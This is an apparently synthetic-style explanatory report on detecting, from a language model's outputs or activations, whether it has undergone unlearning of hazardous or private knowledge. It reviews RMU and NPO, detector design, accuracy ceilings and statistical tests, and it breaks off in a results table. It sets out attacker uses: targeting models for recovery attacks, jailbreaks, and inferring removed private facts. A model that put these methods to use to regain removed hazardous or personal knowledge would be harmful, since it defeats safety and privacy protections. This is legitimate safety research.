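# Detecting from its outputs whether a language model has undergone unlearning

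## What unlearning changes in a model, and who would want to detect it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It also learns things that its developers may later want to remove. Machine unlearning changes a trained model, called the original model, so that it behaves as if it lacked some chosen data or knowledge, without training it again from scratch. The result is called the unlearned model. Most research on unlearning tests whether the knowledge is really gone, while newer work examines whether the unlearning itself can be detected. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals by their outputs, some of which were unrelated to the removed topic. The classifiers were over 90% accurate in many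 settings.

Developers have three main reasons to unlearn, according to *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025): privacy law, copyright and safety. A language model can memorise and repeat personal details or long passages of a novel. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later set the decision aside, and that several newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted articles. For safety, developers may want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They usually train models to refuse such requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a cleverly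 built prompt, called a jailbreak. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge stays safer even after a successful jailbreak.

The cleanest way to remove data would be to delete it from the training set and train a new model on what remains. This new model, called the retrained reference, is the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, and a developer who can afford it has no need for unlearning because, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check*, they can deploy the retrained model instead. For hazardous knowledge, it is also often unclear what data a retrained reference would leave out. A privacy request names particular records, but nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology.

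### The objective and two ways of meeting it

Unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text. The forget set $D_f$ holds the material whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ holds material on which behaviour should stay the same. Starting from the original weights, the developer searches for new weights $\theta_u$ that make a weighted sum of two losses small:

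$$\theta_u = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still performs well on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. No term in this sum measures how easily the new model can be told apart from the old one. The retain loss protects behaviour only on $D_r$ and only by the measure the developer chose, but each training step changes weights that the model also uses for everything else.

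Two methods recur in the detection research. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss in this form:

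$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f} \left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_f) - c\,u \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r} \left\| h_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}^{(l)}(x_r) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $h_\theta^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for the text $x$, averaged over its tokens, in the model under modification, and $h_{\theta_0}^{(l)}(x)$ is the same quantity in a frozen copy of the original. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector that the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number $c$ sets the target vector's length, $\alpha$ is the retain weight (the $\lambda$ of the general objective), and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the set. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards one meaningless point and keeps those for retain-set text where they were. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for every hazardous question. Dang and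 colleagues show that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on output probabilities instead. It grew out of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training: the model takes steps that make forget-set answers less likely. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A step stays about as large after the model has lost the answer as before, and the model soon produces gibberish on everything. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced it with a loss that cannot fall below zero:

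$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\left( 1 + \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta} \right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt from the forget set and $y$ is its answer. The model being modified gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the original model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. NPO trains the model to find each forget-set answer less likely than the original did. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and the positive number $\beta$ controls how quickly this factor shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The factor is 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal, and approaches 0 as $r$ does. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.18 once the answer is ten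 times less likely than before. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The formula has no retain term, so developers commonly add an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies the two methods by their intended effect. NPO is meant to remove the knowledge, though it may not succeed, while RMU is meant to control behaviour without necessarily removing the internal traces.

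### The prompts

Four collections of prompts come up again and again in this research.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote to measure hazardous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues train on a forget set of related documents, such as biology papers, rather than on the questions themselves. The questions then test whether the forgetting extends beyond those documents.

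MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, is used to check whether the model keeps its other knowledge. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy on WMDP while leaving accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged. One version of Li and colleagues' paper describes CUT, a relative of RMU that steers activations along a direction computed from "novice" and "expert" prompts. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, but MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer-security questions did drop sharply, so most MMLU prompts, but not all, are unrelated prompts, meaning prompts that ask nothing about the removed topic.

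According to Papernotes' summary, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues) takes unrelated prompts from both MMLU and UltraChat. UltraChat's prompts are conversational and further from the exam format.

TOFU contains biographies of 200 invented authors, in the form of 4,000 questions and answers. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them (trains it further on a small dataset) and then tries to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have read about them anywhere else. Unlike WMDP, TOFU therefore lets the researcher build a retrained reference with little compute, by repeating the fine-tuning without the authors in question.

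### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone examining a model of unknown history might ask whether it has undergone unlearning, what the developer removed, or whether the removed knowledge can be recovered. This report covers the first question. The other two have larger literatures, and answering one question does not settle the others.

Most work on recovery starts from a model already known to have undergone unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can restore behaviour that a model appeared to have lost, which suggests that unlearning had only suppressed the information. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, observe that an adversary may be able to identify what the developer removed even when no query retrieves the knowledge itself. Identifying it can be harmful on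 its own. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, describe a clinical assistant whose developer suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. An odd refusal to discuss exactly that pair reveals the link.

The choice of comparison model also matters. Even perfect unlearning would make a model differ from the original on forget-set prompts, since that is its purpose. A trace (any systematic difference that unlearning leaves between the two models) is more surprising on unrelated prompts, where the retain loss was supposed to keep behaviour fixed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) instead compares an unlearned model with the retrained reference, and reports that an adversary can tell them apart. That result bears more directly on the quality of the unlearning, since those two models would ideally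 behave alike.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is an older idea than language-model unlearning. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers, which give a probability for each of several categories an input might belong to. The attacker holds a particular record, queries the classifier before and after a deletion, and combines the two sets of probabilities by joining them or taking their difference. A second classifier, trained by the attacker on imitation models with known deletions, then predicts whether that record was the one deleted. On a decision tree that generalised well, the attack reached an AUC of 0.89, while the standard attack on the original model alone did barely better than guessing. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

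The experiments included models that the developer had retrained from scratch, so the leak came from the availability of two versions, not from imperfect unlearning. The attack required a candidate record, access to both versions of the target, and numerical probabilities. A detector of unlearning in language models may not need these. The attack stopped working when the model's owner published only the predicted category.

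### What the person asking can see

At the lowest level of access, a user types a prompt and reads the answer, so the words of the answer are the only evidence. Au and colleagues treat this as the normal condition for commercial services.

A middle level of access adds numbers from the end of the computation. Some services return token scores, which measure how strongly the model favoured each possible next token. The pre-logit activations are the model's last internal vector, which the final step converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These activations can carry distinctions that are lost when the model outputs a single word. But few users of a hosted service will see them, so a detector that depends on them can be used in far fewer situations than one that needs only text.

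At the highest level of access, the investigator has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model, and can inspect every layer or compute gradients. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that a trustworthy audit requires this level of access, because a model may pass every behavioural check and still retain the information internally.

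Having the original model for comparison is a separate advantage that can come with any of these levels. It isn't rare. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that people who request a deletion have typically used the model before and after it.

### Who would ask

An attacker would want to detect unlearning in order to choose a target. Recovery attacks take time and computing power, and a model that shows signs of unlearning may still contain something worth recovering. How much a detector helps depends on what the developer has disclosed, and an attacker doesn't need one if the developer has announced the unlearning. A detector would help more under an arrangement that Li and colleagues propose, in which a company serves the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved researchers. Someone with a stolen account would want to know which model was answering.

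Researchers can use detection to test an unlearning method, because a model can score very well on benchmarks despite having changed in ways the benchmarks don't measure. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a stricter audit and could still detect the supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence.

An auditor, or a person who has asked for their data to be deleted, wants evidence that the deletion took place. The GDPR doesn't specify how to test a trained model for the influence of deleted data, and the available tests can mislead. Gulati and Wunder retrained a small model without a set of book excerpts, then ran a common test for whether those excerpts had been in its training data. The AUC should have been near 0.5 but was 0.257, so the test would have rejected a genuine deletion, apparently because it compared the excerpts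 with the wrong kind of unseen text. With better-matched text, the AUC was 0.523. A trace of unlearning, meanwhile, indicates only that a developer ran some procedure on the model, not that a given person's data is gone.

Evidence that assures an auditor that a model has unlearned data may also help an attacker. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) have the provider, who holds the models from before and after unlearning, measure how far the probability of each answer fell and check that it fell more for the requested data than for the rest. They scored eleven methods on TOFU for this kind of evidence, leakage to outsiders, forgetting and retained ability, and none did well on all four. NPO gave the provider clear evidence and leaked little, but it damaged the model's retained abilities. RMU also gave clear evidence, but its answers on the removed data stood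 out to an outsider who saw only the deployed model.

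## How the detector is built, from prompts to a verdict on a model

Nobody has a list of words that unlearned models favour, so researchers usually collect many answers from a model before and after unlearning and train a classifier to tell which version wrote each one. Researchers had already shown that classifiers can distinguish between answers from different companies' models.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, as they stood in late 2024 and early 2025) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

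Models from one family are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues used a classifier to compare four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 two at a time, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. But it separated the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from its chat-trained version with 96.8% accuracy, even though the two share most of their training. An unlearned model also starts from its original's weights, so it is not obvious beforehand how similar the two models' answers will be.

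### Collecting the answers

Chen and colleagues applied this design to the original and unlearned versions of the same model. They took four open models that could already follow instructions (Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, with sizes in billions of parameters) and used RMU or NPO to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures. They then had both versions of each model answer the same questions in free text, and labeled each answer by the version that produced it.

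Both versions answer the same questions, so the classifier can't use the topic of a question to tell them apart. If one version had answered more virology questions than the other, a classifier could score well by recognising virology. The test questions are also different from the training questions, so memorising particular answers doesn't help.

Training the classifier requires both the original model and its unlearned version. An attacker who can reach only a hosted model of unknown history doesn't have both, but could download an open model, run an unlearning method on it, train a classifier on that pair and apply it to the hosted model. Chen and colleagues tested whether classifiers transfer between their four models. Those trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi transferred reasonably well, but those trained on LLaMA transferred poorly.

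### Turning an answer into a vector

Answers range from one word to several paragraphs, but a small neural network takes an input of fixed size. Chen and colleagues therefore pass each answer through LLM2Vec, which turns text of any length into a single vector.

LLM2Vec is a converted language model. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its internal vector for a token reflects only that token and the ones before it. This suits text generation, but it makes for a poor summary of a whole passage. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, convert such a model in three steps:

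1. They lift the left-to-right restriction, so that every token can draw on every other token.
2. They hide some of the tokens in Wikipedia text and train the model to fill them in, using the words on both sides.
3. They run each sentence through the model twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. They train the model to give the two passes similar vectors, and to give other sentences dissimilar ones.

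The vector for the whole text is then the average of its token vectors. The first step alone makes the vectors worse, because the model wasn't trained to work that way. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average score across 56 datasets that test text vectors fell from 44.0 to 30.6. It rose to 48.8 after the second step and 56.2 after the third.

Vectors do well on those datasets mostly by capturing what a text means. But on unrelated prompts, both versions of a model may give the same correct answer and differ only in how they phrase it. To address this, Sun and colleagues trained LLM2Vec further on the classification task itself, using the first 512 tokens of each answer. Their comparisons suggest that the choice of encoder matters most when the texts are hard to tell apart. Replacing LLM2Vec with BERT, an encoder from 2018, lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 91.1% on the five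 chatbots, and from 87.3% to 66.0% on four models without chat training, whose outputs resemble each other more.

Chen and colleagues' detector feeds the vector into a two-layer network. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the vector's entries and applies a simple nonlinear function to each. The second layer combines the results into a score for "original" or "unlearned". Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on the training answers.

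### Reading activations instead of text

A second version of the detector uses the model's pre-logit activations instead of its text. A pre-logit activation is the last internal vector the model computes before scoring possible next tokens. Chen and colleagues record this vector for each token the model generates, combine the vectors into one for the whole answer, and train another two-layer network on these combined vectors.

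The original and unlearned models' activations can differ even when their words don't. Suppose the original gives some word a probability of 60% and the unlearned version gives it 55%. Both will usually write that word, and when they do, the text is the same, but the activations differ every time. This helps explain why the activation detector generally exceeds 90% on unrelated prompts after RMU, even where the text detector does much worse.

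However, an investigator with this much access may not need a classifier. Anyone who also has the original model's weights can run the same text through both models and compare their activations directly. A mismatch larger than rounding error shows that the weights have changed. Still, the classifier works on questions that were not in its training data, so the shift in activations must follow a regular pattern.

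### What the classifier has to see in training

Chen and colleagues tested two of their design choices on text answers from LLaMA-3.1-8B after RMU. For the training data, they compared a classifier trained only on answers to WMDP questions with one trained on half WMDP and half MMLU answers. They also replaced the standard two-layer classifier head, the small network that reads the vector, with a residual one, which adds a layer's input back to its output.

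| Training answers | Classifier head | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP only | two-layer | 95.49% | 51.83% | 55.21% |
| Half WMDP, half MMLU | two-layer | 93.24% | 78.87% | 67.60% |
| Half WMDP, half MMLU | residual | 94.67% | 81.23% | 69.57% |

A classifier trained only on WMDP answers does very well on new WMDP answers but is close to chance on MMLU. This is probably because it can reach 95% by spotting the nonsensical answers that RMU causes on hazardous questions, so it doesn't have to learn anything subtler. MMLU answers rarely break down in this way, so the classifier has to learn another cue when they are added to the training set. Adding them lowers its WMDP score by only about two points.

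Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to one of four prompt collections and tested them on the other three. Accuracy in identifying which of four models wrote an answer never fell below 88.3%. Models from different companies seem to have habits that show up in almost any answer, whereas RMU seems to have a strong effect on answers to one kind of question and a weak effect on others.

The UltraChat results are the better test of whether the weak effect is general, because neither training set contained any UltraChat answers. Accuracy on UltraChat rose from 55.21% to 67.60% when MMLU answers were added to the training set, so part of what the classifier learned from exam answers also applies to conversation. Accuracy on MMLU was still 11 points higher, which suggests that another part is specific to exam answers. Training a classifier on MMLU answers alone would show whether the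 WMDP answers contribute anything to detection on unrelated prompts.

This result is also in some tension with the threat that motivates the research. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't have the forget set and therefore asks unrelated questions, but half of the training answers in their successful set-up respond to questions on the removed topic. An attacker could still get such answers by guessing that a developer would want to remove knowledge of biological weapons, and running RMU on an open model with public documents. This would be harder if the developer had removed something private.

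Changing the head raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Differences that small could easily come from which answers were in the test set, so the two-layer network probably isn't what limits the detector's accuracy. But both heads take the same LLM2Vec vector as input, so neither can use information the encoder discarded. The comparison therefore can't show that the detector uses all the relevant information in the text, and Sun and colleagues' results with BERT give reason to suspect that a better encoder would capture more.

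### The ceiling for any detector

No classifier can separate two models that write the same things equally often, so there must be a limit on accuracy that depends only on the models. To state it, pick a prompt at random from some collection. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original answers with the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the unlearned version does. The total variation distance between them is

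$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \left| P(A) - Q(A) \right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left| P(x) - Q(x) \right|$$

where $A$ can be any set of texts. In words, look for the set of texts that one model produces much more often than the other, and take the difference between the two probabilities. The distance is 0 when the models behave identically and 1 when no text could come from both.

The best possible detector knows both probabilities for every text and always names the model with the higher one. If half of the answers come from each model, its accuracy is

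$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{P(x), Q(x)\} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

The equality holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Over all texts, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the same result for telling human from AI writing, stated as a minimum error of $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$.

Suppose the unlearned version behaves exactly like the original 80% of the time and otherwise writes something the original never would. The distance is then 0.2, and no detector can exceed 60% accuracy, because it can catch all the strange answers but can only guess at the rest.

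The formula also lets us use a detector to measure how far apart two models' outputs are, because a true accuracy of $a$ implies a distance of at least $2a - 1$. The 78.87% accuracy for LLaMA on MMLU therefore suggests a distance of at least about 0.58, apart from sampling error. That is large for prompts on which the retain loss was supposed to keep behaviour fixed.

Low accuracy may mean that the models are similar or that the detector is bad. In the training-mix experiment, both classifiers faced the same two models and the same kind of question. The 51.83% accuracy of the classifier trained only on WMDP implies a distance of at least 0.04, but the other classifier showed that the distance was far larger. A detector's failure on an unlearned model therefore doesn't show that the model carries no trace of unlearning.

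#### Why processing the text cannot help

Every detector transforms the text in some way before deciding, but no transformation $g$ can make the two models easier to separate than the formula allows, as long as $g$ works the same way whichever model wrote the text. Suppose a detector $f$ takes $g(x)$ as input instead of the text $x$. Applying $g$ and then $f$ is itself a detector that takes $x$ as input, so the formula's ceiling already covers it. This is also true if $g$ is random, provided the randomness doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

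Encoding an answer with LLM2Vec and cutting it off after 512 tokens are both transformations of this kind. They can make the evidence easier for a small network to use, but they can't add to it. A service that rewrites every answer before the user sees it also applies such a transformation, so it may lower the limit on how well a detector can do but can't raise it.

The argument also applies to comparing text with activations. A model computes next-token scores from its pre-logit activations, then uses them to sample a token. If unlearning leaves this last step unchanged, as it does when RMU edits only middle layers, the text is a processed form of the activations, so the ceiling for text can't be higher than the ceiling for the full sequence of activations. If the unlearning method also changes the last step, the ceiling for text could be higher.

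#### False alarms

An accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between the two models, which matters to someone who would act on the result. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which concerns human and AI writing, restates a result that the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The same mathematics applies to original and unlearned models. If TV were exactly 0.58, a detector that flagged only 1% of the original's answers could catch at most 59% of the unlearned version's.

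### Whether 53.68% differs from guessing

Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, an online listing of benchmark results, reports 53.68% detection accuracy for Zephyr-7B after RMU. A detector that guesses will score a little above 50% about half the time, so whether this result can be distinguished from guessing depends on how many answers were in the test set.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out the statistics for exactly this kind of experiment. To decide whether two samples come from the same source, they label the examples by sample, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sources are identical, each label is as good as a coin toss. With $n$ test examples, the accuracy $\hat a$ then follows approximately a normal distribution around one half:

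$$\hat{a} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\frac{1}{2},\; \frac{1}{4n}\right)$$

An accuracy differs significantly from chance, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, if it is more than $1.96/(2\sqrt{n})$ away from one half, where $n$ is the number of test answers. A difference of 3.68 percentage points is significant only with about 710 or more answers.

Each test set probably held 710 answers, 355 from each version of the model. This size is inferred from rounded percentages. Of the fourteen precise accuracies published for text answers after RMU, nine equal a whole number divided by 710 when rounded to two decimals, such as 560/710 for 78.87% and 368/710 for 51.83%. Chance would produce about one such match. The other five don't fit. One of them is 53.68%, and the nearest score possible with 710 answers is 381 correct, or 53.66%.

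If the inference is right, the Zephyr result is borderline significant, and the data are compatible with any true accuracy from about 50% to 57%. It is also one of many results across models, methods and prompt collections, a few of which would be borderline even if unlearning left no trace. The text detector has therefore not clearly beaten guessing on Zephyr. By the same calculation, the 55.21% on UltraChat from LLaMA's WMDP-only classifier is significantly above chance (guessing would land that far from 50% less than 1% of the time), but its 51.83% on MMLU is not.

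A more sensitive test would pair the two versions' answers to each question. If the classifier gives both answers the same label, exactly one label is right, so the pair adds no evidence. Among the pairs with different labels, a researcher could count how often the classifier labels both answers correctly and compare that with the 50% expected by chance.

### From single answers to a model

All of these accuracies concern single answers. Someone examining a model can ask it hundreds of questions, and small advantages add up. The simplest method is a majority vote: classify $n$ answers, with $n$ odd, and go with the more common label. If the detector is right with probability $a$ on each answer, the vote goes wrong when more than half of the labels are wrong, which has the probability

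$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} (1-a)^k a^{\,n-k}$$

At 78.87% accuracy, a single answer gives the wrong verdict 21% of the time. Three answers reduce the error to 11.5%, seven to 4.0% and fifteen to 0.6%. The table shows how many answers are needed to reduce the error to 5% or less at four levels of accuracy after RMU.

| Model and prompts | Accuracy per answer | Implied TV, at least | Answers needed |
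|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, WMDP | 93.24% | 0.86 | 3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | 78.87% | 0.58 | 7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, UltraChat | 67.60% | 0.35 | 21 |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU | 53.68% | 0.07 | about 500 |

The last row takes 53.68% as the true accuracy. If the true figure is 50%, no number of answers will help.

When the advantage is small, the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of $2a-1$, so halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, any method needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples to detect a small distance $\delta$ reliably. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between whole collections of answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so any real difference between two models is detectable with enough answers.

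A plain vote also wastes information, because it counts a high-confidence label the same as a low-confidence one. The best method takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models would give each answer, then multiplies the ratios for all the answers. A detector doesn't have access to those probabilities, but it can approximate the method by adding up its confidence scores on a suitable scale.

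#### When the vote misleads

The calculation assumes that the detector is equally accurate on both models, which matters most when accuracy is low. Suppose the 53.68% were the average of 62.36% on the original model's answers and 45% on the unlearned model's. A majority vote over many answers would then classify both models as original, and asking more questions would make the wrong verdict on the unlearned model more likely. This detector would flag about 38% of the original's answers as unlearned and 45% of the unlearned model's, so an investigator who has measured both rates can replace the 50% threshold with one between them, at around 41%.

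The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. That is reasonable if the suspect is one of the two models from training and each answer responds to a different question, drawn at random. It fails if the investigator asks a few questions many times, because a detector that misjudges one answer to a question will probably misjudge others. Suppose there are 500 answers, ten to each of 50 questions, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. These answers give only as much information as about 180 independent ones, and at 53.68% accuracy per answer, the error of the vote is about 16% instead of 5%.

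The problem is more serious when the suspect is neither of the two models used to train the detector. For example, it might be the original model after harmless fine-tuning that shifted its style slightly towards the features the detector uses to identify unlearning. If the detector flags 55% of that model's answers, a majority vote over 1,000 answers will almost always classify the model as unlearned.

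## How accuracy differs between unlearning methods

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the unlearning method. Chen and colleagues applied both NPO and RMU to the same four models, and the gap in accuracy between the two methods was widest on the smallest model, Zephyr-7B. After NPO, the text classifier was 99–100% accurate on all three prompt collections, including the two mostly unrelated to hazardous knowledge. After RMU, it was barely better than chance on MMLU.

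| Method on Zephyr-7B | Signal | WMDP prompts | MMLU prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | text | 99.7–100% | 99–100% |
| RMU | text | 90.56% | 53.68% |
| RMU | pre-logit activations | 99.72% | generally above 90% |

The WMDP figures come from Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on WMDP*. If each test set held 710 answers, the classifier mislabelled at most two answers to WMDP questions after NPO and 67 after RMU.

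Someone with access only to text can detect NPO on Zephyr from one answer to almost any question. To detect RMU on the same model, they would have to ask about weapons or hacking, which means guessing what the developer removed. Access to the activations removes most of this difference.

### What the answers look like

Tiwary and colleagues give example answers from Llama 3 models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors. Asked where the author Ji-Yeon Park was born, the original model answers Seoul. The NPO model also answers Seoul, but it calls her Ji-Yeon Kim and adds a lunar calendar date and her parents' jobs, hairdresser and makeup artist. Asked to suggest a title for one of her books, the RMU model repeats "Ji-Yeon" dozens of times. Asked about another author's books, it produces "you are the correct version of who you are the assistant".

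Those questions all concern removed authors, but an RMU model's answer to an unrelated question can look entirely normal. Chen and colleagues asked Yi-34B, the largest of their four models, which of several options were spatial clustering algorithms. The model picked the correct answer, "All of the above", and gave a reasonable explanation both before and after RMU.

They also checked fluency across many answers by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For an answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

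$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model gave each token a probability of one in twenty, on a geometric average. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a small and much older model, to score Yi-34B's answers before and after RMU. On prompts about the removed topic, the two distributions of perplexity were clearly different. On unrelated prompts they nearly coincided.

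A user who looks for gibberish would notice RMU in answers about viruses but not in answers about history. Yet the text classifier was 95.77% accurate on the same model's MMLU answers. Perplexity reduces each answer to one number, so two sets of answers can have the same distribution of perplexity and still differ in many other ways. The classifier must be using something other than the text's perplexity under GPT-2.

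NPO's high detectability is easier to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to NPO changing the model so aggressively that its answers got worse even on unrelated tasks. The classifier may therefore only be recognising a damaged model. *Seamless Deception* (2026), which studies models trained to hide what they know, raises this objection to Chen and colleagues' work, stating that it is unclear whether unlearned models are identifiable mainly because the methods are so destructive.

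The near-perfect accuracy on NPO is weak evidence that careful unlearning can be detected, because the NPO model answers everything badly. A researcher could test how much this damage affects detection by running NPO at several strengths and plotting accuracy against the loss of general ability. The concern applies less to the RMU result on Yi-34B, where the classifier succeeded on unrelated prompts even though the model showed no visible loss of fluency.

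### How the headline claim changed

In their June 2025 abstract, Chen and colleagues claimed over 90% detection accuracy for prompts on the removed topic. In the published abstract, they claim over 90% "even under forget-irrelevant inputs", meaning unrelated prompts. They also write there that a simple classifier can detect unlearning from a model's "prediction logits or even its textual outputs". For RMU, text alone mostly does not give over 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts, though readers could easily conclude that it does by combining the two statements in the published abstract.

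The text results alone support the June claim. On WMDP prompts, the text classifier's accuracy across the four models ranged from 90.56% to 95.07% after RMU, according to Wizwand, and was at least 99.7% after NPO. With activations instead of text, accuracy after RMU ranged from 98.59% to 100%.

The signal needed to support the published claim of over 90% accuracy depends on the unlearning method. Text alone supports it for NPO, at least on Zephyr. For RMU, the accuracy of text-based detection on MMLU exceeded 90% only for Yi-34B, and even for that model it reached only 87.46% on UltraChat's conversational prompts. The claim holds for RMU in general only if the detector can read pre-logit activations.

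The published abstract refers to logits, but the detector reads the activation vector just before them. For RMU this makes little difference in principle. The model computes the logits, which are its token scores, by multiplying that vector by a fixed matrix. This normally loses no information, because the vocabulary has many more entries than the vector. A service that returned every logit would therefore reveal about as much as the vector does, while one that returned only the top few would reveal less.

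### Do forgotten questions stand out?

Chen and colleagues compare two models' answers to the same questions. Tiwary and colleagues test whether a single unlearned model's answers about removed material look odd next to its other answers. They apply eleven unlearning methods to Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Their attacker sees only the unlearned model's text output.

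The attacker compares a model's answers to questions about the forgotten TOFU authors with its answers to similar questions about new invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data. A retrained reference model has never seen either group, so its answers to the two should not differ noticeably, and the researchers confirmed this at all three model sizes. Any difference in an unlearned model's answers therefore comes from the unlearning and not from the wording of the questions.

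They rate each answer on up to four measures of abnormality:

- how closely its sentence embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) matches any of 100 stock phrases such as "I don't know"
- how compatible a separate language model judges it to be with the statement that the speaker does not know
- how much it repeats itself, taking the highest share of repeated two-, three- or four-token sequences
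- whether it opens in the first person or contains several negations, a measure they use only for a method called DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know"

These measures have different scales, so the researchers turn each into a percentile among the answers to both groups of questions. The abnormality score is the highest percentile:

$$A(\hat{y}) = \max_c \hat{F}_c\big(s_c(\hat{y})\big)$$

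Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $s_c$ is its value on measure $c$, and $\hat{F}_c$ converts that value into a percentile. An answer scores high if it is unusual on even one measure.

The AUROC (called AUC earlier) is then the chance that a random answer about a forgotten author has a higher abnormality score than a random comparison answer. The attacker's advantage is $|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5|$. The absolute value matters because some methods make answers about forgotten authors look less abnormal than comparison answers, and an attacker who notices this can reverse the rule.

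| Method | Attacker's advantage | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GradAscent | 0.10 | 60% |
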